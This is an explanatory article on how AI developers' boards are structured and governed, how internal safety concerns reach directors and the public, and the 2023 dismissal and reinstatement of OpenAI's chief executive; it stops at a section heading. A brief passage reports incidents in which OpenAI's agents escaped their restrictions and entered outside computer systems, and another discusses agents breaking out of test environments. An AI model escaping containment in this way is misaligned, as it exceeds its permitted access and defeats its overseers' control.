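# Boards of AI developers and the disclosure of internal safety concerns

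## What does a company board do, and how do AI developers' boards differ?

A board of directors is the small group of people who hold final authority over a company. The directors choose the chief executive, approve the largest decisions and are legally accountable for how they do so, while managers and staff run the business day to day.

The companies that build the most capable AI systems all have boards, but the boards differ in who picks the directors and what purpose the directors must pursue. A nonprofit controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a trust run by people with no financial stake in the company elects most of the board. Founders with disproportionate voting power dominate board elections at Meta and at Google's parent, Alphabet, while Microsoft has an ordinary corporate board. These differences matter for safety because directors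 can act only on dangers they know about, and they learn most of what they know from the managers they supervise.

### What directors decide, and what they know

OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, the US state whose law governs a large share of big American companies. Under Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board either manages a corporation's business or directs the people who manage it, unless the company's charter (its founding document) assigns the job to someone else. At nearly every large company, the board directs the managers and makes only a fairly short list of big decisions itself. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) lists the usual tasks of a startup's board: hiring and firing senior managers, approving pay, stock options and the budget, and advising on strategy, including a sale of the company. The list does not include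 product releases, so a new AI model comes before the board only if management brings it there or a rule reserves the decision for the directors.

Stockholders ordinarily elect the directors, with one vote per share, and can vote them out. Venture capital firms that invest in a young company typically ask for board seats as well. Fan and Nguyen point out that these firms often also hold most of the stockholder votes, so the board answers largely to them. A charter can also create a special voting share, such as the one Anthropic's trust holds, that gives its holder power over board seats or votes but no claim on profits.

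A body that can elect a company's board does not necessarily run the company. Anthropic's trust can elect and remove the directors who fill a majority of the board's seats, but according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, it has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. To remove him, the trustees would need directors who agreed.

Those directors mostly have other jobs. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, and The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members in October 2026 as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Someone in that position does not watch training runs or talk with the researchers day to day. Management decides what goes into the board's papers, and a director who wants to know more has to guess what to ask for. An independent director (one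 who is not part of management and has no tie judged likely to sway decisions) has less reason than an insider to protect the chief executive, but usually also knows less about what is happening inside the company.

Delaware law also depends on managers' candor. Before making a decision, directors must inform themselves of "all material information reasonably available to them", and they may generally rely in good faith on what officers and experts report. Information about a problem that nobody has reported upward may not count as reasonably available. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, the directors' public explanation was that he had not been consistently candid with them.

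### Three legal forms

A director's fiduciary duty is the legal duty to serve the organization with care and loyalty. A board's mandate is the purpose it is legally bound to pursue and the interests it may or may not consider. Suppose a developer has finished a model, but its safety team wants three more months of testing, and the delay will lose the company many sales. Any board must examine the request carefully and without self-dealing, but its mandate determines which reasons the directors may consider for approving the delay. There are three main kinds of mandate.

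The first is the ordinary corporation. Vice Chancellor Cook (2026), in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P*, a ruling of Delaware's business court, restated the rule that directors must seek to maximize the company's long-term value for its stockholders and may consider other groups only as a means to that end. The board in the example can therefore approve the three months if it thinks a disaster would bring lawsuits and drive customers away, but not on the ground that public safety justifies an overall loss to stockholders.

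Courts rarely review the merits of a board's decision. Under the business judgment rule, the decision stands unless the directors had a conflict of interest, acted in bad faith or were grossly negligent, which in Delaware means something close to reckless. Stockholders are the ones who can sue the directors, usually on the company's behalf. People injured by a product may have a claim against the company for the injury, but not against the directors for weighing the risks badly.

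A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both PBCs. A PBC's board can approve the three months for the sake of people outside the company, even at some cost to investors. On paper, it must give those people some weight, because Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* uses the word "shall" for the directors' duty to balance these interests.

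The same statute then makes the obligation very hard to enforce:

- Directors owe no duty to the outsiders whose interests they must balance, so those outsiders have no claim if the board ignores them.
- A balancing decision satisfies the directors' duties if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Lawyers call this a safe harbor.
- Unless the charter provides otherwise, bad balancing by directors without a conflict of interest does not count as bad faith or disloyalty. A charter that shields directors from damages for carelessness, as many do, therefore shields them here as well.
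- Only stockholders who hold at least 2% of the shares, alone or together, can sue over the balance. At a company listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%.

The last of these makes a large difference at the scale of AI companies. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share, which valued its outstanding shares at about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Two percent of that is about $22 billion, whereas $2 million is about 24,000 shares, which a pension fund or a few well-paid employees could put together. At OpenAI, which was still unlisted in October 2026, the full 2% applies. At both companies, though, only investors can sue, and few investors are likely to sue because the board paid too much attention to returns.

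Cook's ruling of July 29, 2026, shows how such a suit can go. MPower, a PBC that lends to international students, was short of cash in early 2025. Two lenders that already owned about a quarter of its stock offered $20 million, on terms that would raise their stake to nearly 85%. Owners of more than half the stock wrote to the board to protest and ask for a vote. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal without holding one. Stockholders with almost 30% of the company, far above the statutory minimum, then sued and lost at the first stage.

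The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee had no conflict of interest, but complained that it should have searched harder for a better offer. Cook held that this complaint concerned only one of the three interests that PBC directors must balance. To show that the directors had not reasonably informed themselves, stockholders would have to allege facts about all three. The plaintiffs later argued that no balancing had taken place, but they had no facts to support this and had not used their right to ask for the company's books and records before suing.

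Part of the ruling might help a future plaintiff with a safety complaint. If directors must be "informed" about the people a company affects as well as its investors, a board that never asked about harm to outsiders looks more vulnerable to a claim than one that failed to contact a few more bidders. But this extrapolates from a financing dispute, and Cook left open how strictly a court should test directors' efforts to inform themselves.

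The PBC form lets directors put safety ahead of profit, but they have very little to fear if they don't. Anthropic's founders seem to have agreed. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the form allows directors to balance the public interest against stockholder value, but does not make them directly accountable to other stakeholders or align their incentives with the public's.

The third form, the nonprofit, has no stockholders. Its directors serve the purpose in its charter, and money is a means to that purpose. For a nonprofit with a safety mission, the three months of testing are in principle an easy decision, because lost sales matter only so far as they weaken the mission. Enforcement falls mainly to the state attorney general, who acts for the public. Fellow directors can often sue too, but donors, staff and the intended beneficiaries usually cannot. Many nonprofit boards also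 choose their own successors. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, did get a case to court, arguing that it had betrayed its mission by turning to profit. He lost, according to Arroyo (2026) in *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business*.

A nonprofit board has the most freedom to choose safety, but the fewest people check whether it does. OpenAI and Anthropic both use a hybrid structure, in which a nonprofit or a trust holds power over the board of a for-profit company. This is meant to provide the accountability that the public benefit corporation (PBC) statute leaves out, though someone then has to oversee the nonprofit or trust.

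### How a concern travels from an employee to the public

Internal disclosure means staff passing a safety concern to management, a safety body or the board. Public disclosure means releasing safety information to regulators, affected parties, investors or the public. A company can do well at one and badly at the other. In the simplest case, a concern goes through five steps and can get stuck at any of them.

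1. An employee tells a manager. Nothing happens if the employee is afraid of losing the job, or if the manager considers the problem minor or already fixed.
2. The manager takes the matter to a safety body, usually an internal team or committee that applies the developer's safety framework (its published policy on which risks it tests for, what safeguards it requires and who decides). Concerns tend to shrink here. A researcher's unease about behavior that nobody can explain may come out as a test score below the threshold for action.
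3. The safety body, or the chief executive, reports to the board or to one of its committees. If the safety body consists of managers who answer to the chief executive, the person under the most pressure to ship the product may also edit what the directors read.
4. The company tells a regulator, its investors or the people affected. The matter ends here if no law requires a report, or if the company's lawyers conclude that the event was not serious enough to trigger one.
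5. The company or the regulator tells the public. Regulators keep a good deal of what they receive confidential.

Employees can skip steps by writing to a director, a regulator or a journalist, usually at greater personal risk.

PBC status helps little with the last two steps. At least every two years, a PBC must give its stockholders a statement of the objectives its board has set for the public benefit, the standards for measuring progress, and how well the company has met them. The Delaware Code doesn't require the company to make this statement public, though the company's charter or bylaws may. The board also sets the objectives and standards itself, so a statement could be accurate without mentioning a dangerous test result.

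Safety concerns that reach directors may still not become public. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which reviews safety and can require the company to halt a release. According to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, the committee has the final say on new models, and its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, had not commented publicly on recent incidents in which OpenAI's agents had escaped their restrictions and got into outside computer systems. His silence does not show how much the committee knew. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the world should judge AI developers by behavior and results that outsiders can verify. That standard is sensible, but outsiders can apply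 it only to what becomes public at steps four and five.

### The six developers compared

Corporate law does not generally require an AI company's board to have a safety committee. Fan and Nguyen argue that it should, and propose an amendment requiring one at AI startups. The two developers with hybrid structures already have such a committee.

Two of the other four are parts of larger companies. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet. Musk merged his AI company xAI into the rocket maker SpaceX, whose 2026 stock market listing concentrated power in his hands, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. For both, the relevant board is the parent company's, which also oversees other businesses such as search advertising or rockets. "None confirmed" in the table means it is not established that the board has a dedicated AI safety committee. A committee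 with a wider remit, such as audit, risk or public policy, may still cover AI safety.

| Developer | Legal form, late 2026 | Who elects the board | Board-level AI safety body |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation appoints the company's directors | SSC of the nonprofit's board |
| Anthropic | PBC, listed on Nasdaq | The trust elects four of seven directors; the co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote on the rest | Safety and risk committee |
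| Google DeepMind | Unit of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation | Alphabet's stockholders; the two founders hold about half the votes | None confirmed |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Stockholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes | None confirmed |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary corporation | SpaceX's stockholders; voting power is concentrated in Musk | None confirmed |
| Microsoft | Ordinary corporation | Stockholders, one vote per share; no controlling holder | None confirmed |

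## Should a board put long-term risk ahead of commercial pressure?

Even a board that serves only its stockholders has commercial reasons for some caution. Economists and lawyers have argued for decades over whether directors should ever choose caution that costs stockholders money overall and mostly protects other people. The question is harder for AI developers because the harm they could cause may far exceed what the companies are worth.

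### An invented release decision

An example with invented numbers makes the disagreement easier to follow. A developer's board must decide whether to release a new model. The release would earn the company $3 billion and be worth another $4 billion to users. It also carries a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, for example by helping someone engineer a pandemic. The company is worth $500 billion, so it can lose no more than that.

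The stockholders make a profit of $3 billion and face an expected loss of $0.5 billion (0.1% of $500 billion), for a net gain of $2.5 billion. Society as a whole gets $7 billion in benefits and bears $10 billion in expected harm, a net loss of $3 billion. People outside the company face an expected loss of $5.5 billion, even after counting the users' gains and all the compensation the company could pay before it ran out of money.

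The answer depends on the size of the risk. Stockholders gain from the release if the chance of disaster is below 0.6%, but society gains only if it is below 0.07%. Above 0.6%, even a board that cares only about profit would withhold the model, and below 0.07%, even a board that gives everyone's dollars equal weight would release it. The board's purpose therefore affects the decision only between those two thresholds. Nobody can currently measure a new model's risk well enough to tell 0.07% from 0.6%, so in practice the board's purpose determines whether it favors stockholders or society when the risk is unclear.

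### Reasons to protect outsiders

In a 1970 essay, the economist Milton Friedman argued that companies should pursue profit alone. On this view, dealing with harm to outsiders is the government's job. In the best-known reply, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales point out that governments cannot regulate every harm well, and that the company causing a harm can sometimes prevent it more cheaply than anyone can repair it. For example, leaving coal unburned costs less than scrubbing the pollution out of the air afterward. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, applies Hart and Zingales's ideas to OpenAI and Anthropic.

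Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it run), it cannot recall the copies. Misuse is easiest to prevent before release, when hardly anyone outside the company knows what the model can do.

Hart and Zingales want companies to serve stockholders' welfare, which includes their moral concerns as well as their financial interests, but this falls short of a duty to the public. It protects outsiders only if stockholders care about them, and Hart and Zingales explain why even that may not be enough. Suppose a bidder offers a premium for a company's shares and plans to raise profits by dropping its safeguards. Each small stockholder knows that one vote will not decide the matter, feels little responsibility for the result, and sells. Boards that expect such bids drop the safeguards themselves to keep bidders away. Hart and Zingales call this amoral drift. Their remedies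 include charter provisions, shares with unequal votes and boards like those of charitable foundations, all of which take power away from ordinary stockholders.

Limited liability widens the gap between private and public interest. Stockholders can lose what they put into a company, but victims normally cannot claim the stockholders' other property. In the invented case, that leaves others to bear $9.5 trillion of possible harm. If the company had to pay for all the harm, its expected loss would be $10 billion and its own stockholders would refuse the release. Lawmakers could address this problem directly, for instance by making developers carry insurance, which would help with harms in the billions. But no insurer could pay out $10 trillion either, so someone has to act before the largest harms occur.

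Investors who own a slice of the whole stock market have a selfish reason to prefer caution, because a $10 trillion disaster would hit their other holdings too. But an ordinary board has to maximize the value of its own company, not its stockholders' portfolios.

The argument about time, unlike the one about outsiders, does not support changing a company's purpose. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) cites evidence that American managers discount future returns at about twice their companies' cost of capital. If the right rate is 8% a year, a $100 million loss ten years away should count as about $46 million today, but at 16% it counts as about $23 million. Managers who reason this way hurt their own stockholders, so a board needs no special mandate to correct them, only patience and good information about distant risks.

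A company may also benefit from making promises that investors cannot undo. Thomsen and colleagues build on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people gain by limiting their own future choices. Employees may work more loyally for a company that promises them stable jobs, but only if they believe it will keep the promise even when layoffs would be profitable. Such a promise is more believable when the owner cannot sell their shares or demand dividends.

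Before billions of dollars are at stake, a developer can easily promise its safety researchers that their findings can stop a launch. If investors can replace the directors when keeping that promise would be expensive, the researchers have less reason to believe it, and perhaps less reason to report bad news. In *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, Hwang and Lund (2025) defend a broader version of this idea, which they call the "purposeful enterprise" theory, to explain why companies without stockholder control survive in industries from brewing to AI.

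An irrevocable promise also protects directors who turn out to be foolish. Anthropic's designers evidently worried about this, because they let a large enough majority of stockholders change the terms of its trust without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call that provision a "kill switch". It makes Anthropic's promise weaker than a Danish foundation's, but it may also have led investors to pay more for their shares.

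### If a rival would release anyway

Now suppose a rival would release an equally risky model with 90% probability if the company held back, and that a second release would add no benefit or danger. Holding back alone then cuts society's expected loss by only $0.3 billion, from $3 billion to $2.7 billion. The company still gives up $2.5 billion, of which an average of $2.25 billion goes to the rival's stockholders.

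Fried and Reiter, who study corporate law at Harvard, make the same objection without calculations. They expect companies without a mission to rush into whatever profitable business a more careful company abandons, so special boards at one or two developers would do the public little good. They also cite a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic relaxed its safety policy in February 2026. Anthropic had previously paused work on models it classified as dangerous, but said it would no longer do so if a competitor had released a comparable or better model.

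But the objection depends heavily on the assumption that the two companies' risks do not add together. Suppose instead that each model carries its own 0.1% chance of disaster, while users need only one of them. If the rival goes ahead, the company's restraint removes $10 billion of expected harm and costs society almost nothing, because the rival serves the users and earns the profit. If the rival also holds back, society gains the original $3 billion. On average, restraint is then worth about $9.3 billion, more than three times its value with no rival.

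The better assumption depends on the danger. A model that gives dangerous biological know-how to anyone with an internet connection is closer to the $0.3 billion case, because a second copy of the same knowledge changes little. Agents that break out of their developer's own test environment are closer to the $9.3 billion case, because each developer's containment can fail separately. "Someone else will do it anyway" is therefore a fairly good argument about the first danger but a poor one about the second.

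The 90% is also a guess, and every developer has a financial reason to guess high. If they are all convinced that their rivals will go ahead, they will all go ahead. When the two companies' risks are not additive, restraint is worth $3 billion multiplied by the chance that the rival also holds back. A company that could raise that chance from 10% to 50%, perhaps by supporting a binding rule, would increase the value of its own restraint from $0.3 billion to $1.5 billion. So a careful board should ask what the company is doing to change its rivals' behavior, as well as what it is doing about its own models.

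### Directors who answer to nobody

Fried and Reiter think mission-minded directors may do too much, as well as too little, which is what critics usually expect. Profit is measurable, and investors can replace directors who fail to deliver it. "Benefit humanity" is so open-ended that nobody can write a contract rewarding directors for achieving it. Fried and Reiter describe directors on a board with both purposes as "agents without principals", who can excuse poor returns by pointing to the mission and neglect of the mission by pointing to investors.

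Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to give it a separate board, controlled by independent directors who chose their successors. The directors could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission, while Unilever kept control of finance and operations. The two sides settled their conflicts in private for about twenty years. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of the company selling its ice cream in Israel.

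Counterboycotts followed, several US states sold their Unilever securities, and the two sides went to court. During the fight, Unilever's chief executive resigned and the group lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022, Unilever gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories it controls. The directors had hurt investors and achieved the opposite of their own goal. Fried and Reiter see the same double failure in the OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive in November 2023, which the board reversed within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

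Two cases are thin evidence. Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with self-appointed directors able to override them, and they do not compare the failure rate with that of ordinary boards. Companies with ordinary boards have had disasters too, such as Boeing's 737 MAX crashes. Fried has also served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

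It is also unclear what to conclude from the two episodes. In both, the directors had enough power to start a fight but not enough to win it. That could be a reason to give such directors less power, as Fried and Reiter suggest, or to avoid giving them only partial power. Fried and Reiter say they do not know whether OpenAI's arrangement is good for society, but they claim more firmly that investors should regard it as risky.

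A separate objection concerns legitimacy. Friedman argued that a manager who spends stockholders' money on social causes is in effect taxing them and deciding how to spend the proceeds, without having been elected. This objection has some force against a small group that decides what benefits humanity and then picks its own successors. But in the invented case, the release imposes an expected loss of $5.5 billion on outsiders who didn't vote for it either. The board lacks the public's consent whichever way it decides, so it seems odd to demand consent only from those who want to wait.

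Whether a board has enough technical expertise depends more on its directors than on whether its mandate puts long-term risk first. A specialist in public health or diplomacy may struggle to judge a model evaluation, but so may a retired bank executive on an ordinary board. Either board can address this by appointing directors who understand the technology and giving them access to the people who built it.

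### Money, staff and general rules

A board's legal power does little good if the people it depends on can leave. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* gives the most developed version of this objection. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic designed their structures to restrain stockholders but left their missions exposed to "superstakeholders", meaning employees paid partly in equity and big technology companies that supply money and computing power. Both groups profit from growth, and AI developers depend on them unusually heavily. The obvious example is the walkout that OpenAI employees threatened in 2023.

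Investors can also pressure a board through the terms of their funding, without outvoting any director. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, notes that OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would have turned the money into debt unless the company adopted a more conventional for-profit structure.

The risk of losing staff can also push a board toward safety. Fried and Reiter report that some of the researchers best known for caring about safety eventually left OpenAI after the chief executive returned. A developer that wants to keep such people may need a board they trust. The strength of this pressure depends on which staff are hardest to replace and how much of their wealth is in the company's shares. Safety staff whose savings depend mostly on the next launch feel some of the same pressure as investors.

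The final objection is that lawmakers should write the same rules for everyone and stop relying on individual boards. Leo Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, stresses "the enduring importance of external regulation" for the corporate use of AI. A common rule solves the problem of rivals that release anyway, at least among the companies it covers, and voters can remove the lawmakers who write it.

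Fried and Reiter accept, however, that governments have limited ability to regulate a technology that changes so quickly. Until a rule exists, someone has to decide what to do with a model that is ready now, and the regulators who later write the rules get much of their information from companies. Strine also warns about corporations undermining regulation. A board whose only purpose is stockholder value has a strong reason to lobby against a rule that would cost the company money, while directors with a wider purpose could at least support it. General rules are better than one company's restraint, but the board's purpose still matters.

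### Three mandates in practice

The three main mandates lead to different answers in the invented case. The table shows the highest chance of disaster that a board could accept under each mandate if its directors applied it honestly.

| Mandate | What the directors weigh | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize stockholder value | $3 billion in profit against a loss capped at $500 billion | 0.6% |
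| Balance all interests, with every dollar equal | $7 billion in total benefits against $10 trillion in harm | 0.07% |
| Consider only the mission on safety matters | $4 billion in benefits to users against $10 trillion in harm | 0.04% |

Only the balancing figure depends on weights that the directors choose. Delaware's public benefit corporation statute does not set these weights, and Fried and Reiter point out that a board could give profit a third of the weight or a fifth. A board could also give profit nearly all the weight, which makes the character of the directors and the people who appoint them unusually important.

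OpenAI's charter contains a mission-only rule for safety and security issues, which requires directors to ignore stockholders' financial interests. Such a rule can be too strict by the standard of total welfare: at a risk of 0.05%, the board in the example would refuse a release that leaves society $2 billion better off. It can also be much looser than it appears, because it doesn't stop directors from overestimating a model's benefits. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. Ebrahim observes that earlier versions included the word "safely", and argues that its removal makes the directors harder to hold to account on safety. If the directors in the example sincerely expected the new model to bring users $20 billion in benefits instead of $4 billion, they could accept a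 risk of 0.2% without considering profit.

Someone also has to decide which matters count as safety issues. Fried and Reiter expect safety questions to arise in many AI projects, so the rule would apply widely. Managers could narrow its reach by presenting a questionable launch as an ordinary product decision.

A board's mandate probably also affects what directors hear. If a board may consider only stockholder value, a 0.1% risk of catastrophe would not change its decision in the invented case, so managers have little reason to report it and directors have little reason to ask. A mission-only board would treat the same estimate as decisive, which gives worried employees a reason to speak up but also gives managers who want the launch a reason to lower the estimate before the board sees it. A stricter mandate therefore makes it more important that employees can reach the board without going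 through management.

### Evidence from other industries

AI developers are still too few and too new for a useful statistical comparison of their mandates. Other industries offer larger samples, but none matches the problem very closely.

Denmark has many companies owned by industrial foundations, which are independent nonprofits whose main aim is to preserve a business. Thomsen and colleagues compared these companies with companies under other kinds of owners. The foundations kept their companies longer, and the companies replaced managers less often, borrowed less, scored higher on an index of long-term behavior in finance, investment and employment, and survived longer. This supports the claim that ownership affects a company's time horizon. But founders choose whether to set up a foundation, and those who do may already have built steadier companies. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues later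 disclosed in *Corrigendum* (2019) that nine industrial foundations had helped pay for the research project behind the study, including the foundation that controls the drug company Novo Nordisk.

The Danish companies mainly protected themselves. A company can borrow little, keep its managers and last a century while doing great harm to outsiders. In *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, Eldar and Ørberg distinguish nonprofits that own a business to earn money for their causes from those that own one to make it follow a mission. In a shorter piece, *Is It Really About Purpose?* (2025), they argue that enthusiasts for nonprofit control, including Hwang and Lund, often blur this distinction.

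Fried and Reiter apply the same distinction to Novo Nordisk and to the chocolate maker Hershey, whose controlling trust supports a school. Novo Nordisk's foundation and Hershey's trust both need healthy profits to do their charitable work, so they rarely conflict with other investors. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, may have to stop a profitable project to fulfill its purpose. The Danish record shows that unusual owners can run large companies successfully for a long time, but it provides much less evidence of what they do when their mission conflicts with profit.

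*Foundation Ownership and Sustainability*, a broader study by David Schröder and Steen Thomsen, comes closer to measuring effects on outsiders. It follows listed companies from 2003 to 2020 and matches those owned by foundations with others of similar size. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, written by Schröder's co-author, reports that the foundation-owned companies scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings across 28 countries. Copenhagen Business School reports that they kept up this performance through the 2008 financial crisis while other companies cut back, and that it did not hurt their financial results. Companies owned by charitable foundations generally did better than those owned by family foundations, as one would expect if the owner's purpose matters.

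However, these ratings reward policies and published information as well as results, and a high score is weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe. The research also found that responsibility cost nothing, so its lesson is limited for the invented case, where responsibility costs stockholders $2.5 billion.

In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies performed better financially when there was more distance between the foundation's board and the company's managers. They suggest that distant directors receive information in roughly the form that outside owners would, and so judge the company more objectively. By that reasoning, having the same people on the foundation's board and the company's board is a weakness. In April 2026, all but one of the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sat on the company's board.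 But the study was about attention to profit, and safety information does not come in quarterly accounts, so too much distance might leave directors with only the information managers choose to send.

Nursing homes provide a better test of whether profit pressure hurts people who cannot easily protect themselves. Residents and their families have trouble judging the quality of care in advance, much as the public has trouble judging a model's safety. *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 82 studies with results from 1965 to 2003. In 40 of the studies, every statistically significant difference favored nonprofit homes, while in three, every one favored for-profit homes. In the pooled results, nonprofit homes had about 11% more or better-qualified staffing and 9% lower odds of pressure sores. They also used physical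 restraints slightly less and did slightly better on official inspections, but chance could explain those differences.

Nonprofit homes may also attract different residents, so a simple comparison could mislead. In *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) addressed this more directly by tracking American nursing homes before and after private equity firms bought them, and using patients' distance from different homes to correct for differences in who went to each. The purchases raised short-term deaths among patients on Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, by about 10%. Nurse staffing fell, and the public cost of each stay rose by 11%. Many of the homes were already for-profit before the sale, which suggests that the strength of the profit motive matters as well as the legal form.

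This is probably the strongest evidence that owners' incentives can affect safety. The one lesson that carries over to AI developers is that strong pressure for returns can lead a company to save on things customers cannot see. The evidence does not show that a nonprofit board would stop a dangerous model. Nursing homes cause harms frequent enough to count, inspectors visit them, and a nonprofit home does not need to raise tens of billions of dollars to stay in business.

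Banks are a better match for rare, very large losses. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) studied large American bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. They built an index of the strength and independence of each bank's risk management, based on factors such as whether the chief risk officer was among the five best-paid executives, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, less exposure to extreme losses and better share performance during it. However, a cautious culture may lead banks both to pay their risk officers well and to lend carefully, so the results may reflect that culture rather than the effect of risk management.

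The banks in the study had ordinary stockholders and no special mission. If the result also holds for AI developers, a developer can reduce some dangers without changing its legal purpose by giving the person responsible for safety high rank, pay that does not depend on the next launch, and direct access to the board. But a bank eventually bears the losses from its bad loans, so its risk officer and its stockholders want many of the same things. A safety chief at an AI developer may have to argue for a delay that protects only people outside the company, and the directors would have to decide whether they are allowed to consider those people's interests.

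## What happened when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023?

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Tuesday night, they had agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four were set to leave the board. The directors' main complaint was that Altman had kept them from getting the information they needed to do their job.

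### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Training large models cost far more than donors would give, so in 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. OpenAI called it a "capped-profit" company. Investors could earn only up to a fixed multiple of their investment, which was 100 times for the first group, and profits beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit.

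The nonprofit's board also governed the subsidiary. Its directors chose their own successors, and investors elected none of them. Under rules OpenAI announced in 2019, only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the subsidiary, and only directors without one could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI declared in the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles separate from the company's legal founding documents, that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. OpenAI also warned investors to think of their money as something close to a donation.

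Microsoft accepted these terms. It had invested $13 billion, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024), but had no seat on the board. Formally, the directors could dismiss the chief executive or cancel a product even if every investor objected.

### The six directors

Three of the directors worked at OpenAI and three did not.

| Director | Main job in 2023 | Ties to OpenAI | Position after the crisis |
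|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Co-founder; no direct equity | Chief executive; off the board until March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI and chair of the board | Co-founder; equity | President; off the board |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Co-founder; equity | Off the board |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Quora's chatbot app, Poe, used OpenAI's models and competed with ChatGPT | Still a director |
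| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | No job or equity | Off the board |
| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | No job or equity; had worked for a foundation that gave OpenAI $30 million | Off the board |

The three outside directors needed four of the board's six votes to dismiss Altman, and Sutskever supplied the fourth. Three other outside directors had left earlier in 2023, and the remaining six had not replaced them. With nine directors, the same decision would have taken five votes.

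When it announced the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) said that most of its directors were independent. That was true of the four who remained, but outsiders had held only half the board's seats that morning.

### Five days in November

The directors announced on Friday that a review had led them to conclude that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but they gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Fan and Nguyen cite Brockman's account that she was the only member of management who knew of the plan in advance. The directors also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay on as president. He resigned the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people had left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

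By Saturday, investors and employees were pressing for Altman's return, and sources told reporters that the board was willing to have him back. Many employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and employees were unlikely to get that price if the company had no leader.

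On Sunday the directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming service Twitch, as the second interim chief in three days, and Murati went back to her old job.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced on Monday that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory inside Microsoft. By Fan and Nguyen's count, nearly 670 of about 700 OpenAI employees signed a letter that day threatening to follow them. Later counts put the total above 700 out of about 770. The signatories wanted the whole board to step down and Altman and Brockman to return. They also asked for two new lead independent directors, suggesting Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and Will Hurd, a former congressman who had sat on OpenAI's board until that summer. Murati's name came first on the letter. Sutskever also signed it and wrote publicly that he regretted his part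 in the dismissal.

Microsoft had assured the employees that it had a job for every one of them. Although Microsoft had no vote on the board, this offer made their threat to leave believable. They could leave together and continue similar research, still using Microsoft's computers. Without the offer, several hundred people would have had to look for work separately, and some would probably have stayed.

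Late on Tuesday, November 21, the two sides agreed in principle that Altman would return as chief executive under a new board of Taylor, the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Neither Altman nor Brockman regained his board seat, and the new directors would oversee an independent review of what had happened. Microsoft gained an observer, who could attend board meetings but not vote. In a message to staff that OpenAI published later that month, Altman said the company had not lost any employees or customers.

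### What the directors said they had not been told

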